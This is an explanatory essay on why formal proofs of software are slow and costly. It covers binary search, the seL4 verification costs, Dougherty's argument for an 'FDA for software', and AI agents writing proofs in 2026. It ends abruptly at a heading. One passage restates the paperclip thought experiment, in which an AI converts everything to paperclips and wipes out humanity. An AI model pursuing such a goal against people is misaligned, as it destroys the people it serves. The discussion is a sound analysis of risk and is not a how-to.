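# Proof obligations in software companies: why they are slow and costly, and whether regulation can force their use

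## What is a proof obligation, and what would an "FDA for software" do?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A machine usually checks each step of the proof. Most software firms instead rely on testing, which means running the program on some inputs and looking at the results. Unlike a test, a proof covers every input the program could receive, as long as its assumptions hold.

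A proof obligation is a logical statement that a person or machine must prove before a program counts as correct. The idea is about as old as programming. *Deductive Program Verification* (Filliâtre, 2011) describes one of the first proofs of a program's correctness, a three-page paper from 1949 in which Alan Turing verified a routine for computing factorials. Turing attached mathematical assertions, the forerunners of today's proof obligations, to points in the routine's flowchart so that a reader could check them one at a time and conclude that the whole routine was correct.

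Few firms take on such obligations. Hillel Wayne writes in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* that even most people who write software for high-stakes uses, such as medical devices and aircraft, do without them. Quinn Dougherty, a proof engineer (someone who writes and maintains machine-checked proofs about software), explains this by how companies behave and half-seriously proposes an "FDA-But-For-Software" as a remedy. A small program can illustrate the work of the proof engineers in his argument.

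### A worked example: binary search

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by repeated halving. To look for 37 in a million numbers sorted in ascending order, it checks the middle number. If that number is less than 37, the first half cannot contain 37, so the search repeats on the second half. Twenty checks are enough for a million numbers.

Programmers often get binary search wrong. *Binary Search Variants* (Dasdan, 2026) reports that Jon Bentley, who taught courses at IBM and Bell Labs, asked professional programmers to write one and gave them thirty minutes to test and fix their code. About 90 per cent still had bugs. A 1988 study found correct versions in only five of twenty textbooks.

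In this correct version, A is the list, n is its length, and t is the value sought. Positions run from 0 to n − 1. The variable lo marks the first position still to be searched, and hi marks the position just after the last one.

```
lo = 0
hi = n
while lo < hi:
    m = lo + (hi - lo) / 2     (rounded down)
    if A[m] = t:  return m
    if A[m] < t:  lo = m + 1
    else:         hi = m
return -1
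```

The specification consists of a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition, which must be true when the program starts, is that A is in ascending order and n is at most 2,147,483,647, the largest number that fits in a signed 32-bit integer. The postcondition, which must be true when the program finishes, is that the result is the position of an entry equal to t, or −1 if there is no such entry.

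That last clause is easy to forget, and without it a program that always returned −1 would meet the specification. Filliâtre gives a similar example with sorting. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that overwrites the whole list with one repeated value meets it.

Getting from the specification to the obligations is partly mechanical. Tony Hoare's notation {P} s {Q} means that if the program fragment s starts with P true and finishes, then Q is true afterwards. Edsger Dijkstra added a method for working backwards from Q through the code to find the least that must be true beforehand, which he called the weakest precondition, wp(s, Q). The remaining step is to prove P ⇒ wp(s, Q), which verification tools split into many small statements.

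For each loop, the programmer has to supply an invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass. In this program, the invariant is that 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi ≤ n, every entry before position lo is less than t, and every entry from position hi onwards is greater than t.

One obligation is that whenever the program reads A[m], the index m must lie between 0 and n − 1. Inside the loop, lo < hi, so hi − lo is at least 1, and half of it, rounded down, is at least 0 and less than hi − lo. Adding lo gives lo ≤ m < hi. By the invariant, lo ≥ 0 and hi ≤ n, so m is in range, which discharges the obligation.

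The programmer must also show that the loop ends, by naming a quantity that falls on every pass and cannot drop below zero. The gap hi − lo is one such quantity. Setting lo to m + 1 shrinks it because m is at least lo, and setting hi to m shrinks it because m is less than hi.

Proving that the answer is right takes a little more argument. Take the branch where the program sets lo to m + 1. Afterwards the invariant must hold again, including the part that says every entry before lo is less than t. Hoare's rule for assignments is to substitute the new value and check that the resulting statement was true just before the assignment, so the obligation is to prove that every entry before position m + 1 is less than t. The program takes this branch only when A[m] < t. Any position k before m + 1 is at most m, and the list is in ascending order, so A[k] ≤ A[m] < t. The other branch works the same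 way. At the start there are no entries before lo or from hi onwards, so the invariant holds. If the loop ends without finding t, lo equals hi, and the entries before lo and from hi onwards make up the entire list, so no entry equals t and returning −1 is correct.

Dasdan planted faults in six versions of the search and ran each through Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The errors Dafny reported correspond to the proof obligations. If the loop above continues while lo ≤ hi instead of stopping at lo = hi, it can read one entry past the end, and Dafny reported an index out of range. In a variant where hi marks the last position still being searched, writing hi = m instead of hi = m − 1 can leave the gap the same size forever, and Dafny reported that the quantity meant to decrease might not decrease. A search for the leftmost copy of a value failed its postcondition because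 it stopped at the first copy it found.

### Who does the proving

Software proves most obligations of this size automatically. Dafny, for example, passes them to an automated prover named Z3. Filliâtre reported that by 2011 such provers could fully verify a binary search, including termination and arithmetic, within a second.

When the automated prover fails, the programmer can break the step into smaller ones by adding assertions to the code. If that fails too, the programmer turns to a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean. The programmer writes the proof as a series of commands, for instance to argue by induction or to apply a known law of arithmetic, and the proof assistant checks that every step follows. Writing such a proof is slow and takes expertise. Xavier Leroy and his team built CompCert, a compiler for the C language, and proved it correct in Coq this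 way.

Automated solvers and proof assistants also fail differently. In *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a later post, Dougherty explains that the common type of automated solver returns yes, gives a counterexample, or runs on without an answer, in which case the user learns nothing about how close the proof was. A proof assistant cannot reliably tell a nearly finished proof from a hopeless one either, but it leaves a script that another engineer can read.

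### The midpoint fault

Most people would first write one line of the program differently, as m = (lo + hi) / 2. For ordinary whole numbers the two formulas always give the same result, and every step of the proof above still works with almost no change.

Computer integers are not ordinary whole numbers, though. A signed 32-bit integer stops at 2,147,483,647, and in Java a sum beyond that wraps round to the negative end of the range. Take lo = 1,500,000,000 and hi = 2,000,000,000. The true sum is 3,500,000,000, and the machine stores −794,967,296. Half of that is −397,483,648, so the program tries to read an entry at a negative position, when the right midpoint was 1,750,000,000. (A real search through two billion entries would break before it got that far. Once it drops the lower half, lo is just over one billion and the next sum is already about three billion.)

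Joshua Bloch used this line when he wrote the binary search in Java's standard library. According to *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006), the bug stayed there for about nine years, until it broke someone's program and was reported to Sun, the company behind Java. Bentley's book *Programming Pearls* had the same bug in a version that Bentley had proved correct and tested. The bug appears only in lists of about a billion entries or more, which nobody expected in the 1980s.

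Bentley's logic was fine, but as Filliâtre notes, his proof does not consider overflow, so it is a proof about integers of unlimited size. Hoare had already mentioned the danger in a footnote to his 1971 proof of a different routine.

Modern tools leave the same choice open. One user on the mailing list of Frama-C, a toolset for analysing C programs, described checking a tutorial binary search under the "exact" integer model, where there was "no overflow to worry about". In *Binary search in C annotated in ACSL*, Marché and Filliâtre used the same toolset to check the faulty midpoint with overflow taken into account, and the obligation could not be proved. Dafny's default integers have no upper limit, so Dasdan had to write an extra assertion that lo + hi fits in 32 bits. Dafny rejects the faulty line only with that assertion, because otherwise there is no obligation to rule out overflow.

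Bloch's proposed fixes included lo + (hi − lo) / 2, and the documentation of SBV, a verification library for Haskell, shows an automatic check that this formula neither overflows nor gives a wrong value. But his original fix for C and C++ relied on behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined, and he corrected the post in 2008 after a Nokia engineer, Antoine Trux, pointed this out. Python's standard library still uses the plain average, Dasdan observes, and gets correct results because Python's integers grow as large as they need to. So whether the line is a bug depends on how the language handles integers. Bloch concluded that proving a program correct is not enough, and that programmers must test it too.

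Proof engineers use the term "trusted base" for everything that a proof takes for granted, including the hardware, the compiler, the model of arithmetic and the proof checker itself. A team can shrink the trusted base but never remove it. An early version of Filliâtre's verification tool, Why, produced a complete Coq proof for each program, which Coq could then recheck. After a redesign it no longer did, and users had to trust more of Why's own code. Filliâtre adds that even the early version could go wrong if it translated the program into logic incorrectly. Ideally, a person would write the specification and then have to trust only a small proof checker, as a speaker describes in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

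A separate weakness is that code can meet its specification exactly even when the specification doesn't capture what people need to be true in the world. This is the specification gap. Wayne distinguishes verification, which shows that the code matches the specification, from validation, which shows that the specification matches what the client wants. A proof about the code cannot provide validation.

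### Approval regulation

Nothing described so far obliges a firm to prove anything. A company may sell most products without prior approval, and the state or the courts step in later if a product does harm. Under approval regulation, the maker may not sell the product until a regulator has accepted the maker's evidence, so the burden of proof lies with the maker. The usual example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews evidence on new drugs and many medical devices before they go on sale. "Proof" in this legal sense means convincing evidence, such as a clinical trial, and need not be mathematical.

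Several people have proposed extending the model. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that approval regulation for the most advanced AI systems deserves serious consideration, and notes that the FDA has already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. In August 2026, the agency asked for comments on how it should evaluate devices built on generative AI before they reach the market (The National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

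### Dougherty's argument

*Speedrunning 4 Mistakes You Make When Your Alignment Strategy Is Based on Formal Proof*, a short post Dougherty published on the forum LessWrong on 16 February 2023, argues against the hope that formal proof could solve AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. Dougherty says he has spent four years working with proof assistants, that a customer once paid him a lot of money for formal verification, and that he has made four or five failed attempts at alignment since 2021.

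Dougherty's experience is also fairly narrow. In the comments, he describes himself as a Coq developer who has spent about two hours in three years thinking about the more automatic branches of the field, which is why he used "formal proof" rather than "formal verification" in his title. When a commenter who works on software for autonomous cars suggested proving more modest properties of the ordinary code around a neural network, such as that a module does not leak memory, he agreed. His pessimism is about proof as an alignment strategy and what firms will tolerate.

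One of the four mistakes is to forget that "the proof is not the product". From there the argument runs:

1. A firm that cares about proofs attracts staff who care about proofs and puts off staff who care about users.
2. Suppose a firm manages to hire both kinds of people and they get along. The proof team is still too slow for the product team, and everyone starts to resent each other.
3. Investors press the firm to fire the proof engineers.
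4. A regulator might make it illegal to fire them.
5. That would buy real assurance under some threat models and not under others. (A threat model is a stated account of what can go wrong, who or what causes it, and what they are able to do.)

His only evidence for the claim about staff is a comparison of two cryptocurrencies. Ethereum, which moved fast and broke things, had a far higher price than Cardano, whose developers used formal verification. He concedes in a footnote that Ethereum's head start probably accounts for most of the difference, and says he keeps the example because he has an anecdotal sense that Ethereum's community is healthier. He gives no data for the claims about slowness, resentment and investors, which seem to come from his own experience.

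Dougherty suggests a regulator only as a "maybe". Read literally, his proposal would ban companies from dismissing a certain kind of engineer, which is not how the FDA works. A more natural reading is that the regulator would require proofs before a product could be sold. Companies would then have good reason to keep the engineers who write the proofs, without a law about dismissals. The two rules could have quite different effects, since a company can keep engineers on the payroll without giving them anything useful to prove.

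In his last claim, Dougherty gives up on the remedy when the threat is a disaster with no survivors. A penalty only deters a firm that expects to be around to face it, and if everyone is dead, he writes, it does not matter what the regulator would have done to the company. He calls this disaster "paperclips", after a thought experiment about an AI that converts everything on Earth into paperclips because that was its goal. Humanity would have to be lucky every time to avoid it, since the AI would need to succeed only once.

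## Why does proof work fall behind product work?

The seL4 microkernel provides useful figures for testing Dougherty's claim that a proof team is too slow for the product team beside it, because its developers kept unusually full records of how they spent their time. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the machine, and a microkernel keeps only what has to run that way and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian research organisation, wrote seL4 from scratch with several partners. By July 2009 they had a machine-checked proof that its C code does what its specification describes, assuming that the compiler, the hardware and a few other things work correctly.

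### What seL4 cost

The seL4 kernel has only 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. Its proof, including libraries and some machine-generated parts, took 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 23 for every line of C. That is roughly 3,500 printed pages, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4. By 2015 the proof files had grown to around 500,000 lines. CompCert needed less proof for its size, with more than five lines for each line of the compiler, according to Donaldson's *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). Donaldson worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years before he turned to randomised testing, largely because he could not get proofs to work at scale.

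The time spent matters more than the number of lines written. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports that building the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. Two of those went into a prototype in the programming language Haskell, including design, documentation and testing, and the C version took another two person-months. The proof took about 20 person-years. About nine of them went into tools, libraries and proof automation that other projects could reuse, and 11 went into proofs about seL4 itself.

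The verification burden is the effort of proving a program correct divided by the effort of writing it with ordinary testing. Dougherty gets a burden of 5 for seL4 by dividing 20 person-years of proof by 4 of programming. The 4 comes from SLOCCount, a tool that uses a program's length to estimate the effort it should take, and is not the time the programming actually took. Other figures from the same project give quite different burdens.

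| Cost of proof (person-years) | Cost of kernel (person-years) | Burden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20, everything | 4, SLOCCount's estimate | 5 |
| 20, everything | 2.2, actual | 9 |
| 11, proofs about seL4 only | 2.2, actual | 5 |
| 6, the team's forecast for a similar kernel | 2.2, actual | just under 3 |

A firm with no tools or experience should probably expect something closer to 9 than to 3. The lowest figure is a forecast that assumes the team has already done the job once.

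The cost of the unproved version is also debatable. One article from around 2012 concluded from seL4's figures that verified software costs about 25 times as much as software with no verification, testing or quality control. Toby (2015), a member of the seL4 team replying on the project's mailing list, guessed that the number came from dividing the project's whole effort, around 25 person-years, by one person-year for a simple kernel. He thought it meaningless to compare verified software with "rubbish". He has a point, but many product teams ship lightly tested software, and their managers probably have its cost in mind. The worked example below uses a burden of 5, which is a fair middle figure.

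seL4 cost $362 per line of code, and the team thinks that repeating the work would cost $127 per line. Klein and colleagues call their own cost low compared with a rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. (An earlier paper by the team gave the rule of thumb as $10,000, which they now say was a typo.) *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which presents an operating system built on seL4, says that most systems could not justify a nearly identical cost of $350 a line.

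Both judgements make sense. At the same rate per person-year, SLOCCount's estimate for an ordinary kernel of this size is about $64 a line. seL4's proof would be cheap for a firm that already pays for top-level certification, but a firm that ships after ordinary testing would pay more than five times as much as before.

Between 2009 and 2014, the team put in about another 8.5 person-years on proofs about security, an optimised path through the kernel, the compiled machine code and how to start the system in a known state. Some of these proofs took less work because the first proof existed. The proof that programs cannot tamper with data they have no right to change took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of what the team thinks it would have taken to prove directly on the C code.

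### What a change costs

A proof covers one version of a program. When someone changes the code, proof engineers have to find and fix the parts of the proof that no longer work (proof repair) and write new proofs for whatever is new. Klein and colleagues said they could not give a general figure for this work, but they recorded several cases.

| Change to seL4 | Time to design and write | Time to re-verify |
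| --- | --- | --- |
| Small local optimisation | about 1 day | 2–3 days |
| System call that batches several existing ones | 1 day | about a week or less |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Redesigned scheduler | not given | 9 person-months |
| Reply capabilities | not given | about 1 person-year |

The amount of code a change affects is a poor guide to the proof work it requires. Adding reply capabilities to the seL4 kernel changed less than 5 per cent of the code, yet re-verifying the kernel took about 17 per cent of the original proof effort. In seL4, a capability is a token that names an object and carries the right to use it. A reply capability is a single-use token that the kernel creates when a program receives a message, so that the program can answer, and deletes immediately afterwards.

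Creating and deleting tokens is safe only if a long list of conditions holds. The kernel had previously done both in a few carefully controlled places, but now it did them in the middle of message-passing, so the team had to prove the conditions again along many new paths through the code. Some of the conditions turned out to be false there, so the team had to write special-case proofs or change the kernel's invariants, and then prove each changed invariant for the whole kernel.

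These invariants work like the loop invariant in binary search, except that they describe the kernel's data as a whole and every operation has to preserve them. For example, one invariant might be that every thread in the scheduler's queue is able to run. Any operation that touches a thread or a queue could break it. The first of the proof's two stages connected the abstract specification to a detailed executable one, and 80 per cent of the effort in that stage went into invariants.

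In a well-known 1979 attack on verification, quoted by Donaldson, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that nobody should expect a changed program to take less work to prove than the first version did. Judging by seL4's record, they were too pessimistic. The largest change in the table, which added 37 per cent to the Haskell prototype and altered another 12 per cent, took about a third of the time the team had already spent on verification. The original verification took so long, though, that a third of that time is still a long wait for a product team.

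The seL4 project existed to produce a proof, yet its developers still wrote code faster than it could be verified. The speed of a microkernel depends heavily on how fast it passes messages between programs. In 2009 the team had an unverified fast path for this that took 224 processor cycles. Verifying it revealed defects in rare cases, and the checks added to fix them raised the count to 259. Further work brought the verified version down to 227, while the best unverified version took 188. Klein and colleagues saw no basic obstacle to verifying the faster code, but the fast path kept changing and each round of re-verification brought a smaller gain. Kernel developers tried out changes on an experimental branch and moved them into the main version only after talks with the verification team. When the 2014 paper came out, some improvements to the scheduler and to the deletion of capabilities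 were still unverified.

### Where the time goes

Before anyone can prove anything about a program, someone has to write down what it must do, and often nobody has. Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development*, interviewed Dafny users who pieced their specifications together from documentation, design documents, tests and existing code, each of which covered only some of the requirements. Two of them, who worked on cryptographic software, first wrote the requirements in English with fixed terms such as MUST and MAY, then used a tool to copy each requirement into the code beside the formal version. This gave the designer some evidence that the programmer had built the right thing, but maintaining the extra translation took a lot of work.

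Much of this work is negotiation. Mike Dodds of Galois, a company that verifies software for clients, explains in *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (2022) that the company spends a large part of its dealings with client engineers settling exactly which properties it will prove.

The seven person-months spent writing seL4's abstract and executable specifications understate the work of specifying it, because the first stage of the proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of these changes had to do with bugs in the design or the algorithms. The team finished specifying the kernel only by proving things about it. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012) is subtitled "Specification is the New Bottleneck", and cites a hypervisor, a program that runs several operating systems on one machine, in which about 2,500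 tokens of C needed 7,700 tokens of annotation.

Proofs also grow faster than the statements they prove. In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues analysed 15,018 lemmas from the seL4 proofs and the two largest software proofs in a public archive of Isabelle work. They found a quadratic relationship, so doubling the size of a statement tends to quadruple the length of its proof.

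Matichuk and colleagues found that lines of proof grow with the square of the statement's size. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* presents this as a rule about effort rather than proof length. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, describes a separate study of seL4 in which effort rose in direct proportion to proof size. Together, the two results suggest that effort also grows with the square of the statement's size. Both rely heavily on one kernel and one proof assistant, so the exact power may not hold for other tools.

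The kernel-wide invariants plausibly explain the pattern, because each operation has to be checked against each invariant. A system with 10 operations and 10 invariants has 100 pairs to check, and a system with 20 of each has 400.

If the rule holds, dividing a system into smaller parts reduces the proof work. One statement of size 10 takes 100 units of proof, while ten separate statements of size 1 take 10 units in total. This reduction is the hope behind *Fast, Secure, Adaptable*, which argues for many small modules with simple specifications and narrow interfaces, and relies on seL4 to keep them apart. The seL4 team was less hopeful about its own work, writing in a passage quoted by Donaldson that interfaces between parts of a proof are "rarely small or stable".

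Some proofs break after trivial edits because the automated solver behind a tool like Dafny relies on rules of thumb and can be very sensitive to how a question is phrased. Donaldson explains that renaming a variable or reordering some assertions can make a previously successful proof fail. Amazon Web Services, which has used Dafny heavily and helped to develop it, reports that code in its production projects stops verifying after small and seemingly unrelated edits. According to Donaldson, engineers on the company's verified authorization engine found that the problem grew with the codebase until it delayed deployments.

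This matters most when a release has to wait for the proof. Galois usually runs its proofs automatically on every change to a client's code, next to the client's tests. The whole check has to finish in under an hour, and often in under 20 minutes. A large proof may take several hours, so the proof engineers split it into pieces that run in parallel or make the tool faster. A failed proof blocks the release. If it does so without good reason, Dodds writes, the client's team will likely turn the proof off. Turning off a proof is a milder step than dismissing the proof engineers, and much easier.

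A firm that falls behind cannot easily catch up by hiring, because few people can do this work. Dodds describes teams that can do it as uncommon, though growing in number. The engineers have to understand the client's system, which may be as hard as writing it, and know their proof tools well enough to modify them, since nearly every project has required extensions to the one Galois uses. Dodds's own team had kept mostly the same members for five years, and its latest proof was about ten times as complex as its early ones. He attributes this to many small improvements that built on one another, and a firm would not gain these by hiring one proof engineer.

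Proof work is also hard to split between people. Product teams like small, independent pieces of work that they can deliver quickly, but Donaldson points out that a small change to the code may force a large change to the proof. The seL4 team divided its proof among its members, but only by designing the methods for each major step to allow this.

The effort is also hard to predict, which may bother a product manager more than the effort itself. Experienced Galois engineers took about nine person-months to verify two algorithms in AWS LibCrypto, Amazon's cryptographic library. AES-256-GCM encrypts data, and SHA-384 computes a fingerprint of it. In Dodds's experience, a few difficult steps take almost all of the effort, and they are more common in code not designed with proof in mind. Programmers had optimised this kind of code for years, and each optimisation needs its own small theorem showing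 that the fast version does the same as the plain one. Software can prove many of these theorems unaided, but the others need a person, and it is very difficult to tell in advance which tools the job will require.

Suppose a proof has 100 steps. Ninety-five take an hour each, and the other five take one to eight weeks each. The easy steps add up to less than two and a half weeks. The whole proof takes about 7 to 42 weeks, and all of that uncertainty comes from the five hard steps.

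Progress on a half-finished proof is just as hard to judge. One reason, according to Donaldson, is that a minor lemma may turn out to need an extra condition, which the engineer must then add to every theorem that depends on it. Matichuk and colleagues blame a lack of experience, since so few projects have verified large real systems. Staples, Kolanski and colleagues, in *Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing*, call estimating size and effort a significant challenge in managing such projects. Dougherty gives the example of a manager at a proof firm who wrongly estimates that it will take two to three years to prove a program the client wrote in two months.

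(All of this describes proofs that people write by hand. Donaldson himself thinks that AI may change the picture.)

### The Dafny interviews

Most of the evidence so far comes from specialists describing their own projects. Mugnier and colleagues studied a wider group, interviewing 14 people for about an hour each between September 2024 and March 2025. All had worked on a Dafny project of more than 500 lines, and several on projects of more than 10,000, in areas such as cryptography, storage and distributed systems. The researchers split the transcripts into 1,081 segments and grouped these by theme.

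Some developers were formal-first, meaning they knew formal methods well before applying them to real software. Others were engineering-first, meaning they were experienced software engineers before they took up verification. When a proof failed, formal-first developers often wanted to find the root cause, while engineering-first developers might prefer the tool to suggest a fix so that they could continue working. In code review, formal-first developers tended to read the specification, while engineering-first developers tended to read the code that would run.

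That partly fits Dougherty's picture of two camps that irritate each other, although these people all supported verification. The gap could well be wider between proof engineers and colleagues who never chose to work with proofs.

The interviews also show where verification adds work. Developers had to write the assertions and lemmas that the solver needed, work out why proofs failed, and then harden the code so that its proofs would still pass after changes to the solver. Reviewers had more to read, because a change could affect the specification, the implementation and the code that Dafny generates in another language. They also had to check the specification, because testing and review are among the few ways to catch a mistake in it.

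The study did not measure time, so it can show which tasks verification adds but not how long they take. The researchers found their participants partly through Dafny's maintainers, so people who gave up on the tool are probably missing. The researchers also warn that confidentiality may have kept some participants from telling everything.

### A backlog, worked through

A hypothetical company releases a new version of its product every two weeks. One component has a proof, and each release includes 4 person-days of coding on that component. At a burden of 5, each release needs 20 person-days of proof work, but the company's one proof engineer supplies only 10 in that time.

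So the backlog grows by 10 person-days with each release. After 13 releases, or half a year, it is 130 person-days, which is 26 weeks of work for the one engineer. By then the engineer has finished 130 person-days of proof, enough for six releases and half of the seventh. The newest version with a complete proof is 14 weeks old, and customers have been running unproved code since the release that followed it.

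In general, if each release contains c days of coding, the burden is b, and the proof engineers supply s days per release, the backlog after n releases is n × (b × c − s) days. It stays at zero only if s is at least b × c. This company could hire a second proof engineer, if it can find one, cut coding on the component to two days a fortnight, or reduce the burden to 2.5.

The example treats every change as new code that needs a first proof, but repairing an existing proof may take more or less work. If every change were like seL4's small optimisations, at two to three days of proof for each day of coding, a release would need 8 to 12 person-days of proof. The engineer would keep up easily at 8 days, but at 12 the backlog after half a year would be 26 person-days, or about five weeks. A single change like reply capabilities, however, would occupy the engineer for about a year, while 26 more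 releases went out.

Waiting can also save work. The engineer needs to prove only the version now on sale, so if the programmers rewrite a feature three times in two months, nobody has to prove the first two rewrites. That shrinks the backlog, and it gives the company a respectable reason to put off the proof until the code settles down, which may never happen if the product is selling well.

### When proofs save time

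Some people who work with proofs report the opposite. The engineering-first developers whom Mugnier and colleagues interviewed particularly valued the freedom to change code. The verifier showed them exactly what a change affected, so they could optimise aggressively without fear of breaking something. Dodds reports that Galois's clients often want proofs so that they can shorten their quality checks and release sooner. In one deployment the proofs had been running for more than four years, over hundreds of code changes. He adds that many small changes need no proof work if the engineers have designed the proof in layers, so that a code change affects only the lowest one.

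In the seL4 project, too, knowing the invariants let the team cut one optimisation from about 20 lines to one. Once the kernel was proved, there were no more implementation bugs to fix, which ended a common kind of change. Before that, the team had found 160 bugs in the C code, 144 of them during verification.

These reports come from people who sell verification, build it or chose to use it, and none of them compares release times with and without proofs. They are still believable because they mostly concern optimisations, which change how code works but not what it does. The specification stays the same, and the proof engineer only has to show that the new code still meets it. Cryptography suits this well. Galois's proofs for LibCrypto, for example, target an interface that is shared with another widely used library and is meant to stay stable, so programmers can keep rewriting the code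 beneath it for speed.

By contrast, when a team adds features every fortnight, each new feature usually changes what the software is supposed to do. The specification then has to change along with the code, and the team may have to prove old invariants again, as happened with reply capabilities. Most product work is of this kind, and it is the work a proof team has the least chance of keeping up with.

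## Does AI that writes proofs remove the delay?

Language models can now write many of the proofs that people used to write by hand. Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that these models will soon make formal verification a normal part of software engineering.

Kleppmann writes that for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would eliminate them, perhaps partly because users, not the developer, bear the cost of a bug. If a company expects the bugs in one component to cost it $50,000, it would lose money by buying a $300,000 proof, but it would save money if AI cut the price to $30,000.

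AI also makes proofs more useful, because someone has to check the code it generates, and Kleppmann would rather have a proof than a human reviewer. He thinks language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs, because the proof checker rejects any nonsense and the model can try again. In December 2025 a specialist still had to guide the process, but Kleppmann could imagine full automation within a few years. He expects that the hard part will then be writing the right specification, and that the last obstacle will be engineers who have not noticed that proofs have become practical.

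Kleppmann's argument is about whether a proof is worth its cost. Even a proof that is well worth it can arrive months after the release, and Dougherty's argument is about this problem of pace.

Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* largely assumes that proofs are cheap and discusses the remaining obstacles. Researchers have written dozens of incompatible formal definitions of C, so a proof based on one may be unusable in a proof based on another. Few compilers are proven correct, so a guarantee about the source code may not hold for the machine code. Proofs made with different tools can rarely be combined. A company whose product mixes several languages and libraries could therefore pay for many proofs and still have none that covers the whole product.

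### Large proofs from 2026

The largest AI-assisted proof about a real program this year is probably the one for xv6, a small Unix-like operating system used for teaching at universities. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe how the two of them verified its kernel at MIT with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs programs until it finishes a task). Their proof covers the machine code that the compiler produced, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct.

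*APAS-VERUS* describes how Brian Milnes implemented a university textbook's algorithms in the programming language Rust with the help of AI agents, then proved them correct with Verus, a verifier for Rust.

| | xv6 | APAS-VERUS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | about 68,000 lines of Rust |
| Specifications, proofs and supporting definitions | 1.27 million lines from agents, 0.33 million from other tools | about 75,000 lines |
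| Calendar time | 102 days | 160 days |
| AI bill | under $3,000 in subscriptions | under $7,000, including an earlier unproved version |
| People | 2 researchers, 6,058 prompts | 1 programmer, 1,123 hours |

The subscriptions for xv6 cost less than 50 cents per line of kernel code, compared with $362 for seL4. The xv6 figure leaves out rented servers and, more importantly, the researchers' time. Together, the researchers sent the agents about 59 prompts a day. Half of the prompts were 13 words or shorter, and many told an agent to finish a particular proof.

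The longer prompts mattered more. Agents were good at completing proofs but poor at choosing the concepts to prove things about. For the file system, for instance, they wrote specifications that described the contents of individual disk blocks, and these became unmanageable until the researchers made the agents define files and directories as abstract objects. Agents also needed help working out which part of the kernel controls which shared data when several processors run at once.

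Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to its goal. The researchers then threw the work away and started again with a more precise request, and three parts of the proof needed three attempts. Kaashoek and Zeldovich blame themselves, because they had not fully understood the problem they were setting. An earlier Galois post, *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, described the human expert as the agent's project manager, and that description still fits.

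Proof repair went much better. The proof is about exact machine code, so recompiling the kernel after any edit breaks large parts of the proof. The researchers updated it 26 times for new versions of xv6, and the median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. By comparison, engineers took two or three days to re-verify a small optimisation to seL4. In the slowest update, which took 12.2 hours, the new code added a check and so changed the specification.

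Changing specifications was also the slowest part of the project, because so many files depended on each one. The same difficulty made reply capabilities laborious to add to seL4. AI seems to have nearly removed the delay for edits that don't change the specification, but shortened it much less for new features.

Rebuilding and checking the whole proof took 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, longer than the one-hour limit Galois sets for checks on its clients' code. An agent later translated the proof into Lean, where it compiled about five times faster.

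Milnes had an easier task in one respect, because textbook algorithms have well-known specifications, but he knew no Rust when he started and learned Verus as he went. He wrote almost 7,000 lines of standards for the agents to read before each task. When they reported that Verus could not do something, he told them to run an experiment, and 107 of the 168 experiments succeeded. His proofs still rest on some unproved axioms about equality.

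A third project needed less steering. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, converted the compression library zlib to Lean with minimal human guidance. The new version passed the library's tests, and Claude proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. De Moura, the chief architect of Lean, writes that nobody expected this to be possible yet, but he points out that zlib is simpler than a database or a distributed system. He gives no hours or token counts. In *who watches the watchers*, kirancodes puts the number of agents at ten.

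Galois is attempting a harder project, *High Voltage*, with the company Math, Inc. The partners aim to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, the code that sets up secure connections in the Linux kernel, and to cut the work from person-years to person-days. If they fail, they plan to publish exactly where the tools fell short.

### What agents can prove unaided

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in August, tests whether agents can write both the code and the proofs for 43 software projects in Lean without months of expert steering. The researchers fix the 2,705 specifications and count a project as solved only if the agent proves every specification for that project. The best agent solved 27 projects, or 63 per cent. Ten projects were not solved by any agent, and on the hardest ones the best agent proved nothing.

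The failures clustered in properties that involve many parts of a program at once. Agents worked on each specification separately, but the project needed a shared library of lemmas. Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* lists similar weaknesses, including invariants, proof repair and long tasks.

Smaller problems are not necessarily easier. In May, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reported that six models, several of them cheap, together met 263 of 423 specifications with ten model calls each. They met only 12 of 62 specifications for arithmetic on very large numbers, which cryptography depends on.

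These scores go out of date quickly. In April, *PROMISE* (2026) concluded that AI proof methods were far from able to handle large verification projects, because their success fell sharply as proofs grew and became more interdependent. By July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) had found that ordinary coding agents such as Claude Code did better than the specialised systems researchers had built. The xv6 proof followed within months, though two experts were in charge of it.

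### Why cheaper proofs may not close the gap

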